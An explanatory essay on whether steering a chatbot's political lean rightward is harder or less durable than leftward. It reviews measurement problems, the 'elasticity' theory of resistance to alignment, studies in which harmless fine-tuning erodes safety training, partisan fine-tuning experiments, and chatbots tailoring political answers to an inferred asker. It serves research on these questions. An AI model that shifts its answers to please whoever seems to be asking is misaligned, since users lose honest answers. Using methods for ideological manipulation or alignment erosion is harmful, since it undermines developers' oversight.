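# Is it harder to train a language model against its political lean than along it?

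## How a chatbot comes to have a political lean, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began giving chatbots political questionnaires, and most of the answers were left of centre. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots on the left.

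A model's lean is the average political direction of its answers on a stated test. The term does not imply that the model holds beliefs. Developers can use further training to steer a model along its lean, which moves its answers further in the same direction, or against it, which moves them in the opposite direction. The dispute is about whether steering takes the same effort and lasts equally long in both directions. This matters because the Trump administration has demanded AI free of ideological bias and Elon Musk has promised a politically neutral Grok. If the usual measurements are right, meeting either goal means steering against the lean.

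### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model through an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, and adjusts its parameters to make each token (a word or part of a word) slightly more probable given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, and the probabilities it gives to possible texts are its pretraining prior. If a prompt asks whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty, a base model has no settled answer. It could continue with an editorial for abolition, a prosecutor's defence of retention, a second exam question or a quarrel on a forum, and the probability of each depends on what tended to follow such words in the training documents. Base models also follow instructions poorly, as Rozado (2025) points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, so companies rarely offer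 them to the public as chatbots.

All later training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of prompts and good responses and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one open training recipe. One pair might match the death-penalty question with a four-paragraph answer on deterrence, wrongful convictions, cost and retribution. After enough pairs, the model will probably produce an orderly answer rather than a forum quarrel. The examples also shape details such as which consideration comes first and whether the answer ends in a verdict. If most of the example answers end by favouring abolition, the model's answers will tend to do so too.

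In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the death-penalty question and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those marks, and the developer then trains the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. If raters regularly prefer the answer that dwells on wrongful convictions to the one that dwells on justice for victims, training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Many of these methods also limit how far the chatbot changes by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

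Harmlessness training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid offensive or dangerous answers. It uses the same tools, with examples and comparisons chosen for this purpose. After it, a model should refuse a request for a tirade about which ethnic group deserves execution, and may respond with a disclaimer even to the plain question. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 chatbot responses that did not pick an option on a political test. Of these, 95% stressed that an AI cannot express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and only 6% refused outright to answer. Harmlessness training could also push answers to the left without anyone intending it, if raters found harsh conservative statements offensive more often than harsh progressive ones.

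Some developers train directly for political restraint. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards responses that closely match a written list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could tell whether the speaker is conservative or liberal.

The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An instruction to stay neutral on contested questions can turn an answer that favors abolition into a survey of both sides. Anthropic reports that its system prompt makes a substantial difference to Claude's responses but is not foolproof.

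The order of the training stages is public for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its base model went through pretraining, a second round on other data and an extension to longer texts, and the version for ordinary instructions then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) give the sizes of the datasets in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*: 4.05 terabytes for the main pretraining corpus, 3 gigabytes for fine-tuning and 810 megabytes for preferences. The pretraining corpus is more than a thousand times larger than the other two combined, but size alone is weak evidence that the lean comes from pretraining. The small datasets may count for far more per word because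 they come last and have exactly the form of a chatbot's conversations.

### How researchers measure a lean

The most common way to measure a chatbot's political lean is a forced-choice questionnaire, and the most common questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 propositions. One of them is "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes." The respondent must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the choices gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The average chatbot in Rozado's 2024 tests scored −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left of centre and libertarian.

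Such numbers are easy to compare across models, but they depend heavily on how the tester asks the question. Röttger and colleagues showed this with ten models from 2023. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed the model to pick an option. Without that pressure, four of the ten models never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant gave one for 75.8% of the propositions. The kind of pressure also mattered. Adding that the user would otherwise lose their job produced more answers from some models and stopped others from answering. Changing only the opening words of the prompt, from asking GPT-3.5 how it perceived a proposition to telling it to state its opinion, moved its position from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance the test's own website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

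The answer format also affected the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a short essay or a podcast statement instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B, the other model in this experiment, did so on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction. This fits a known weakness of multiple-choice tests listed in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which is that models tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. On economic questions, most of the changes were to the right, so the questionnaire alone would have shown a stronger left lean than the essays did.

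These models were old, but the problem persists. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight newer open models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and similar factors. Most still came out left and libertarian on average, but instruction wording, language and format shifted the scores considerably. In defence of the test, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding that different questionnaires mostly point in the same direction. The direction of a lean is fairly robust, but comparing how far two models have moved requires its size, which is not robust. One remedy is repetition. Ceron and colleagues put each of 239 policy statements to a model in 72 versions and drew 30 answers to each version.

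A score near the centre of the compass is also hard to interpret, because it may mean moderate answers or no meaningful answers at all. Debevc and colleagues balanced the order and labels of the options across their trials, and in a design of that kind, random guessing and always picking the first option both average out to the exact middle. This makes it hard to tell whether a base model had a lean before post-training. Rozado's 2024 tests found five base models close to the centre, but 42% of their responses were unusable, compared with 11% for chatbots, and his automatic reading of the answers matched his own only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chatbots. He called the result inconclusive.

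The score also depends on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six chatbots released in 2024 and 2025. With no information about the asker, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the prompt opened with "As a conservative Republican", and rose to 85–93% when the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the chatbots' default answers already suit a left-leaning academic, the sort of person who gives chatbots these questionnaires. They also point to a ceiling, since answers that start at 75% have little room to move further left. The same ceiling would distort any comparison of training in the two directions.

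A second method scores free text. Rozado had chatbots write policy recommendations and remarks on public figures, then counted phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress and had another model grade the viewpoint and tone. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposite sides, such as requests for an essay supporting the death penalty and one opposing it. A grader model checks whether the two responses show equal depth and willingness. This tests even-handedness rather than position on a left-right scale, so a chatbot could write both essays equally well and still favour abolition whenever a user asks for a verdict.

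Free answers are closer to ordinary use, but they have to be graded, usually by another language model. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognized far-left content in 19.2% of cases but far-right content in only 2.0%. A grader with that fault would add its own error to every score. Checking one model against another gives some protection, and Anthropic found that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of a sample, but two graders can agree because they make the same error.

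The third method is to ask people which way models' answers slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans judge the anonymized answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning, and that Democrats saw this slant too, though a milder one. On the death penalty, an Alibaba model answered that abolition promotes fairness and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters placed its answer on the left. They rated a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments from both sides, as neutral. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*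 shows an Amazon model's answer to the same question as fairly right-slanted.

A political lean is always relative to a test or to a group of readers. Such findings are more carefully described as "perceived lean", because they record how a sample of Americans judged the answers and leave open whether a better answer would have sat elsewhere. Hall argues that contested questions of value have no ground truth from which to measure a deviation. Harrison reports that Hall also concedes that an answer that seems neutral to users may be factually wrong, and that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral to them. Questionnaires don't avoid this problem. The makers of the Political Compass fixed its middle point in 2001, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason why it should match the average opinion of any present-day public.

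### Three claims inside one argument

The argument that a left lean is harder to reverse than to reinforce contains three claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

Three claims are in dispute. The first is that steering a model against its lean takes more optimization pressure than steering it equally far along the lean. Optimization pressure is how hard training must push to produce a given change, and researchers can measure it in training examples, in the reward margin between preferred and rejected answers, or in KL divergence from the starting model. The second claim is that the extra pressure is needed because of the pretraining prior and harmlessness training. The third is that a model trained against its lean is less stable than one trained along it, so its answers revert more readily under later training or in unfamiliar conversations.

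An invented example separates three claims: that training a chatbot against its lean takes more examples than training along it, that the difference comes from pretraining, and that a change against the lean is less stable. Suppose a chatbot favours abolishing the death penalty in 70 of 100 answers. Its developer needs 200 training examples to raise that figure to 80, and 400 to lower it to 60 in another copy. The first claim is then true for this chatbot, but the other two are untested. The extra 200 examples may be needed because of the pretraining corpus, but the fine-tuning data or the poor quality of the examples in favour of the death penalty could equally be the reason. To test stability, the developer would have to train both copies further on something unrelated, such as cookery or customer service, and ask the question again. If the copy at 60 climbed back to 68 while the other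 stayed at 80, the third claim would also be true. But the first copy could also stay at 60, even though it took 400 examples to get there.

Changes can differ in stability even when they are equally easy to make. Two hundred examples might be enough to move a model in either direction, but later training might wear away only the rightward change. The source claim assumes that training in one direction is harder. But its core, that pretraining and harmlessness training produced the lean, could be true even of a chatbot that moves equally easily both ways and stays where its developer puts it, because where a lean came from doesn't determine how hard it is to change. A count of left-leaning documents in a corpus is therefore evidence about the lean's source, but not about how hard the lean is to change or whether a change would last.

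There are two views on these claims. The first is that pretraining and harmlessness training have established the lean so firmly that reversing it takes more effort than reinforcing it and produces a less stable model. The second, which draws on Rozado's fine-tuning experiments, is that a modest amount of politically slanted data is enough to move a model's answers to a chosen place on the political spectrum, left or right.

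## The case that a pretrained model resists correction

The idea that a left lean is hard to remove reached a wide public through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk wanted an alternative to ChatGPT, which he saw as having a liberal bias, and xAI released Grok to paying subscribers of X on 8 December 2023. Two weeks later, Oremus's *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned* reported that users on the right were complaining about Grok's liberal answers on diversity programmes, transgender rights and inequality. The psychologist Jordan Peterson found it nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Musk replied, "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense," and added that Grok was still in beta and would improve.

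Rozado gave Grok some of his political tests at the time, and the results were broadly similar to ChatGPT's. He told Oremus this was not too surprising, because the two companies had probably trained on similar text from the internet. That is a reasonable guess, but similar post-training examples could have had the same effect.

By June 2025 Musk was proposing to change the corpus itself. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he wrote that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data" (a foundation model is a large pretrained model). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that he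 also asked X users for "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements. Some of the replies denied the Holocaust, so a corpus that drew on them would contain new errors.

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive". Developers can instead reward the answers they want during post-training, or use a large model to produce a smaller one with an ideological slant. Musk's plan makes most sense if he thought such methods were not enough. xAI's updates did change Grok's answers that summer. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a New York Times test in which more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July and about a third had moved left.

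In a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished in June 2025, Dave Lee agreed that Grok's answers came from its data, but he thought the data were mostly right. A model that learns from all the credible papers on climate change will probably answer that the crisis is real and urgent, because the papers support that answer. To change the answer, xAI would have to limit or slant the knowledge that Grok draws on. Lee's argument gives a good reason to expect trouble on factual questions, where a correction has to contradict a large and consistent body of evidence. It is weaker on a question of value such as the death penalty, because the web holds plenty of able arguments on both sides.

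### From a diagnosis to a mechanism

In his remarks, Musk blames the corpus but does not explain why later training could not overcome it. The death penalty example can fill in the missing steps. Suppose a base model's continuations favour abolition 70% of the time because more of its training documents did. Post-training then uses a far smaller dataset to turn the model into a chatbot, and harmlessness training makes harsh arguments for execution a little less likely still. A developer who wants more answers favouring abolition only has to strengthen an existing tendency, while one who wants more answers favouring execution has to overcome both the corpus and the harmlessness training with only a small dataset.

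KL divergence can measure this. If a model gives an answer with probability *p*, training it to give that answer every time produces a divergence of −ln *p*. That is 0.36 for abolition, which starts at 0.7, and 1.20 for the death penalty, which starts at 0.3, more than three times as much. Part of the difference arises because the second change is larger, and a fair comparison would have to allow for that. In preference training, the penalty usually measures distance from the model at the start of that stage, which is already a chatbot, so the result is the same whether pretraining or fine-tuning produced the starting probabilities.

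The arithmetic covers only how hard it is to reach an unlikely answer. The claim that corrections are unstable requires an explanation of how later training changes the effects of earlier training.

### A language model as a compressor

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most developed account of this kind in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They use the term "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return towards its pretraining distribution when a developer trains it further. Elasticity consists of resistance, which means that training a model away from its base model is harder than training it back, and rebound, which means that the further a model has been trained away, the faster it returns.

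The theory starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A program that assigns a probability to each token can store likely tokens in short codes and unlikely ones in long codes. The ideal code for a token of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The sum of these lengths over a text is its compressed size and, up to a constant, the loss that a language model minimizes in training. A model that fits a dataset better can therefore compress it into fewer bits.

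Ji and colleagues then simplify by treating every text as a string of zeros and ones and arranging all the responses in a dataset as the branches of a tree, each weighted by how often it occurs. A model with a limited number of parameters can learn only the upper layers of the tree, and a larger model can learn more layers. When a model learns several datasets, a branch's weight in the combined tree is the average of its weights in the separate trees, weighted by dataset size. If a response makes up 20% of one dataset and 90% of another that is a thousand times smaller, its weight in the combined tree is 20.07%, so the smaller dataset has hardly any influence.

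The central theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is very large and stands for the pretraining corpus, D₂ is much smaller and stands for the alignment data, and D₃ is smaller again and stands for some later fine-tuning. Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and let *l* be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, after an adjustment that makes the two comparable. The theorem states that as D₃ grows, both numbers rise, and that

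dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, a little further training damages the model's fit to the small dataset about *k* times as fast as its fit to the large one. For OLMo 3, with the main pretraining corpus as D₁ and the fine-tuning data as D₂, *k* would be about 1,350.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one spring is 1,350 times stiffer than the other, it stretches by less than a tenth of a millimetre when the softer one stretches by 10 centimetres. A spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and its stretch represents the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset.

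To apply the theorem to politics, suppose D₁ is a web corpus that leans left, D₂ is a few thousand examples that teach a chatbot to answer further to the right, and D₃ is later training on customer service. If the theorem describes real chatbots, the customer-service training should weaken the political correction long before it affects what the model learned from the web.

### How much the theorem can bear

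The proof assumes that the branch weights of every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few branches carry a large share of the weight. Ji and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation of their work. The assumption is strong because the weights for a web crawl and for a set of polite answers to exam questions probably have very different distributions.

The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define the adjusted number as a constant minus the compression rate, where a lower rate means better compression. A higher adjusted number should therefore mean a better fit, but they interpret it as a worse one. Taken literally, the theorem as printed in 2024 implies that further training improves the fit to both datasets. This may be only a slip in the definition, but the argument about stability depends on the fit getting worse, which the theorem as printed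 does not prove.

A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't account for the order of training. It describes a model that has learned all three datasets together, with each counting in proportion to its size. By that rule, OLMo 3 should behave almost exactly like a base model after fine-tuning, but it starts answering questions. If a small dataset can have that much influence because it comes last, so can a rightward correction, and so can whatever the developer trains on next. The size ratio alone can't determine which of them prevails.

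The theorem also assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, which is a poor fit for political correction. The web already contains thousands of editorials in favour of the death penalty, and a base model can write a passable one. A developer who steers a chatbot to the right is mostly making it produce one kind of familiar text rather than another. That could be easier to achieve and maintain than teaching a model something its corpus never contained.

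### Training forwards and backwards

As well as relying on the theorem, Ji and colleagues tested resistance experimentally. They fine-tuned a base model on a dataset and saved copies 1, 2 and 3, one after each third of the data. Each copy then answered prompts that it had not seen in training. They trained copy 3 on copy 1's answers to move it backwards, and copy 1 on copy 3's answers to move it forwards. They did the same with neighbouring copies and compared the training losses, taking a lower loss to mark the easier direction.

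Ji and colleagues used three base models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B) and three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (safety). The loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely, as these four cases show.

| Base model and dataset | Copies compared | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|---|
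| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 3 and 2 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | 3 and 1 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Llama2-13B, BeaverTails | 3 and 2 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama2-7B, TruthfulQA | 3 and 2 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Gaps of 0.0007 and 0.0002 mean little on their own, especially since the published losses don't include a measure of variation between runs. Still, getting the same result in 27 out of 27 comparisons is hard to attribute to chance, even if the comparisons overlap.

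It is less clear what the losses measure. When one model learns from text that another model wrote, its expected loss is the KL divergence between the two models plus the entropy of the text. The KL divergence is the distance that the experiment is meant to capture. The entropy is how unpredictable the text is even to the model that wrote it. If copy 1 writes plainer and more repetitive answers than copy 3, any model will have a lower loss on them.

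An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose copy 1 had a loss of 0.15 on its own answers and copy 3 had a loss of 0.22 on its own. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the distance between the copies would then account for about 0.017 of the loss going back and 0.015 of the loss going forward, so going forward would be slightly easier. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would show which direction is easier, but Ji and colleagues compare only the total losses.

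Even a true difference in distance would have more than one explanation. Copy 3 had been in copy 1's state earlier in the same run, whereas copy 1 had never seen the data that produced copy 3. Going back may be easier because the model has been in that state before, regardless of the pretraining corpus. One could check by fine-tuning one copy of a model on conservative answers and then progressive ones, and another copy in the reverse order. If this explanation is right, each copy should return most easily to whatever it learned first.

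### Thousands of examples undone by hundreds

The rebound experiment bears more directly on the worry that corrections are unstable. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one version, the positive examples were favourable film reviews from IMDb and the negative ones were unfavourable. The model continued a review from its first two to eight tokens, and a classifier counted the favourable continuations. In the other, the examples were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored the safety of each response.

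With Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, more positive training gave better scores at first. A small number of negative examples then lowered those scores quickly, and the models that had received the most positive training fell fastest and ended up below the others. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the model rebounding from a point far from its pretraining distribution, and the slow phase as resistance once it was close to that distribution.

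The effect grew with the size of the model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones dropped more steeply at first and then more slowly, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed elasticity. The effect also grew with the amount of pretraining. Copies of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens showed progressively more rebound, and the same pattern appeared between 0.1 and 1.0 trillion tokens. Direct preference optimization, with the negative example as the chosen answer and the positive one as the rejected answer, gave similar results on the film reviews.

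These results fit the argument about political lean, because they suggest that the problem will get worse as developers build larger models and pretrain them for longer. But a simpler explanation also fits. Larger models, and models with more pretraining, generally learn faster from a few examples. Ji and colleagues write that larger models respond more strongly to both positive and negative data. A model that learns a new style quickly will also abandon its old one quickly, whether or not the new style resembles its pretraining data. Likewise, a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has learned a lot about how reviews are written, which may help it write unfavourable ones.

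A further run makes the simpler explanation more attractive. To rule out some peculiarity of the positive data, Ji and colleagues trained on unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second, and the models still showed elasticity. If the pretraining distribution lay on the unfavourable side, the favourable examples should have met resistance. The distribution could lie somewhere in the middle, so that either kind of training moves the model away from it and the opposite kind at first moves the model back. In that case, though, the pull towards the middle would favour neither side. For politics, this would suggest that a few hundred examples from one side can undo several thousand from the other, whichever side comes first.

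None of these experiments used political data. They dealt with film reviews and safety, which have clear positive and negative poles, and the second round of training aimed directly at the opposite pole. A company that has moved its chatbot to the right is unlikely to then train it on hundreds of progressive answers. It is more likely to train it on programming or customer service, which these experiments did not test. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout a model's pretraining and alignment.

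### A later test with harmless data

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. To find which examples weaken a model's safety training, they fine-tuned two finished chatbots, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. They computed each example's gradient, which shows how training on it would change the model's parameters. They then fine-tuned separate copies on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with moderate gradients and 3,000 chosen at random.

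All the copies became less safe, but by very different amounts. Before the fine-tuning, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded against Qwen. Afterwards, the figure was 18.4% for the copy with large gradients, 12.7% for the random one and 5.8% for the one with moderate gradients. For LLaMA, it rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9% respectively. So training on harmless material can weaken an earlier correction, as the argument about political lean requires.

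Bach and colleagues also measured how far each copy was from the base model and from the original chatbot, using KL divergence.

| Model | Examples used | Distance from base model | Distance from original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
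| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The copies that lost the most safety were also the nearest to the base model. This is the best support for elasticity outside the original experiments, because the Dolly data was not meant to produce unsafe answers. Bach and colleagues then looked for more direct evidence by checking whether large gradients pointed from the chatbot back towards the base model. In the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than medium-sized ones did, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.41, but in the middle layers there was no difference. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

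The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which require a large change in a chatbot that usually gives long answers. Some of the movement towards the base model may therefore be a change of format, with the loss of safety as a side effect. The experiment doesn't show whether a political correction would survive such a change better or worse than a safety correction does.

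The results also count against the idea that the ratio of dataset sizes determines how fast a correction wears off. Each copy of Qwen had the same pretraining, alignment and number of new examples, yet after fine-tuning, attacks succeeded three times as often on one copy as on another. If political corrections behave the same way, a developer could protect one by choosing later training data carefully, however large the original corpus was.

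### Which way the spring pulls

If elasticity is real and applies to politics, it pulls a chatbot back towards its base model, which can be to the left or right of the chatbot. Elasticity therefore doesn't imply that moves to the right are less stable than moves to the left.

A base model might favour abolition in 60 answers out of 100. If a developer trains one copy to favour it in 80 and another in 40, both copies are 20 answers from the base model, and further training should bring both back towards 60. The progressive copy would be as unstable as the conservative one, even though the base model leans left.

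The outcome changes if the base model leans further left than the chatbot. Suppose the base model stands at 80 and the finished chatbot at 70. Moving the chatbot up to 80 returns it to the base model's position, which should be easy and should last, while moving it down to 60 takes it further from that position and should meet more resistance. If post-training created the lean instead, elasticity would favour the correction to the right. So even if Musk is right about the politics of the internet, the argument holds only if the base model leans further left than the chatbot. Rozado's tests of base models in 2024 were too unreliable to show whether any did.

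### Changing the corpus instead

If elasticity does hold a chatbot close to its corpus, the obvious remedy is to change the corpus. Ji and colleagues say that cleaning the data before pretraining should make the model's final behavior easier to shape, but that it is not cost-effective. Musk's proposal to rewrite the corpus applies the same idea on a far larger scale.

The remedy works only if what a model learns in pretraining lasts through the later stages. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how much text about AI systems went into the pretraining corpus. Models trained on more documents about AI behaving badly behaved worse, and those trained on more documents about AI behaving well behaved better. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

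That is evidence against the view that post-training simply overwrites what a model learned in pretraining, and it makes Musk's plan look less eccentric. The evidence concerns how AI systems behave, though, and a model's politics may depend less directly on its corpus. Documents about AI behavior bear directly on how a chatbot should answer as an AI, whereas an editorial on the death penalty teaches a model what editorials are like and only indirectly which side a chatbot should take.

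The effect also ran in both directions, since documents about good and bad behaviour both left lasting traces. By analogy, a corpus with more conservative writing might produce a chatbot that stays further to the right, and a progressive corpus one that stays further to the left. A direct test of the political claim would need two base models that differ only in the politics of their corpora. If the corpus makes correction difficult, each model should need more examples to move against the lean of its corpus than along it. Any difficulty that both models showed in the same direction would have to come from something else, such as the examples or the test.

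## The case that political answers move easily in either direction

The opposing case rests on experiments that train one copy of an existing model on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, then compare their answers. If pretraining and harmlessness training made the lean hard to shift, the copy trained on right-leaning text should move less far, or need more data to move as far. In most published experiments, it moved about as far or further on similar amounts of data, though some results point the other way.

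### Partisan copies of ordinary models

Rozado ended his 2024 study of political tests with an early experiment of this kind. He used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train two copies of GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT was trained on articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker, passages by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz and Bill McKibben, and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had produced on request. RightWingGPT was trained on articles from National Review and The American Conservative, passages by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers from GPT-3.5. The left-wing collection had 34,434 snippets (7.6 million tokens) and the right-wing one had 31,848 (6.8 million tokens). Training made two passes through each collection.

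After training, RightWingGPT scored on the right of the political tests and LeftWingGPT on the left, which Rozado calls a symmetric effect. He reports the positions as points on charts, so the symmetry is only approximate. If GPT-3.5 started left of centre, like most chatbots in his study, and its two copies ended equally far from the centre, the right-wing copy moved further with 11% less training text.

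Rozado also trained DepolarizingGPT, on 14,293 longer snippets (17.1 million tokens) from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, a book on politics by Steve McIntosh, and synthetic answers that try to combine both sides. The model came out closer to the centre, and Musk and the Trump administration have asked for something more like it than like RightWingGPT. Rozado used two and a half times as much text as for RightWingGPT, but did not test whether less would have been enough.

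In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) steered two smaller open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models on a single graphics card with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Their right-leaning data came from 9,000 posts on Truth Social, a network with a conservative audience, and their left-leaning data from 11,000 posts in Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama3-70B, filtered the posts and wrote an instruction for each post to answer. It also wrote 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples for direct preference optimization.

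Both kinds of data moved the models' answers in the intended direction, whether left or right. Training on raw text without instructions worked poorly, so the form of the data matters as well as its politics. Preference data produced fuller answers. On the death penalty, a copy of Llama3-8B trained on posts answered only that it should not be an option. A copy trained on preferences answered that it perpetuates racial disparities, fails to deter crime and leads to wrongful convictions.

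Agiza and colleagues show the shifts as curves and chart positions but do not compare their sizes. One of their two tests consists of five prompts, two of which are the same question about political ideology. The study is good evidence that a few thousand examples can shift a model's political answers in either direction, but it can't show which direction is easier.

### A thousand pairs on one topic

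In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) measured shifts in both directions on one scale. Starting from Pew Research Center survey questions, they had GPT-4 write roughly 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, each under 100 words, and was told not to mention the leaning.

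Chen and colleagues trained copies of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, each on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one topic and one political side, and tested each copy on all six topics. They removed training questions that touched on any other topic, so a shift on another topic would mean that the model had extended the political lean to that topic. GPT-4 labelled every test answer left, neutral or right. A model's score is its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the largest possible shift is 2.

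The scores below follow from the shares that Chen and colleagues published.

| Model | Training topic | Test topic | Score before | After left-leaning pairs | After right-leaning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Guns | Guns | −0.06 | −0.98 | +0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | Guns | Guns | −0.11 | −0.98 | +0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | Economy | Economy | −0.78 | −1.00 | +0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | Guns | Immigration | −0.02 | −0.76 | −0.02 |
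| GPT-3.5 | Guns | Immigration | −0.29 | −0.95 | +0.71 |

On guns, both models started close to neutral, and training on a thousand pairs moved them nearly to either extreme. This is strong evidence against the idea that models are unusually hard to move rightward, at least when the test questions are on the same topic as the training.

GPT-3.5's answers on the economy started at −0.78, so they could move only 0.22 further left. They moved that full distance to the left and 1.72 to the right. Chen and colleagues rightly describe such rightward shifts as approaching the maximum.

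The results for immigration support easy steering less well. Training on guns moved GPT-3.5's answers on immigration a long way in both directions. In Llama-2-7B, left-leaning pairs about guns moved the answers on immigration 0.74 to the left, but right-leaning pairs did not move them at all. Llama-2-7B started almost exactly at zero on immigration, so a lack of room to move right can't be the reason. The quality of the pairs is not an obvious reason either, because GPT-4 correctly classified 88% of the right-leaning answers about guns and 98% of the left-leaning ones.

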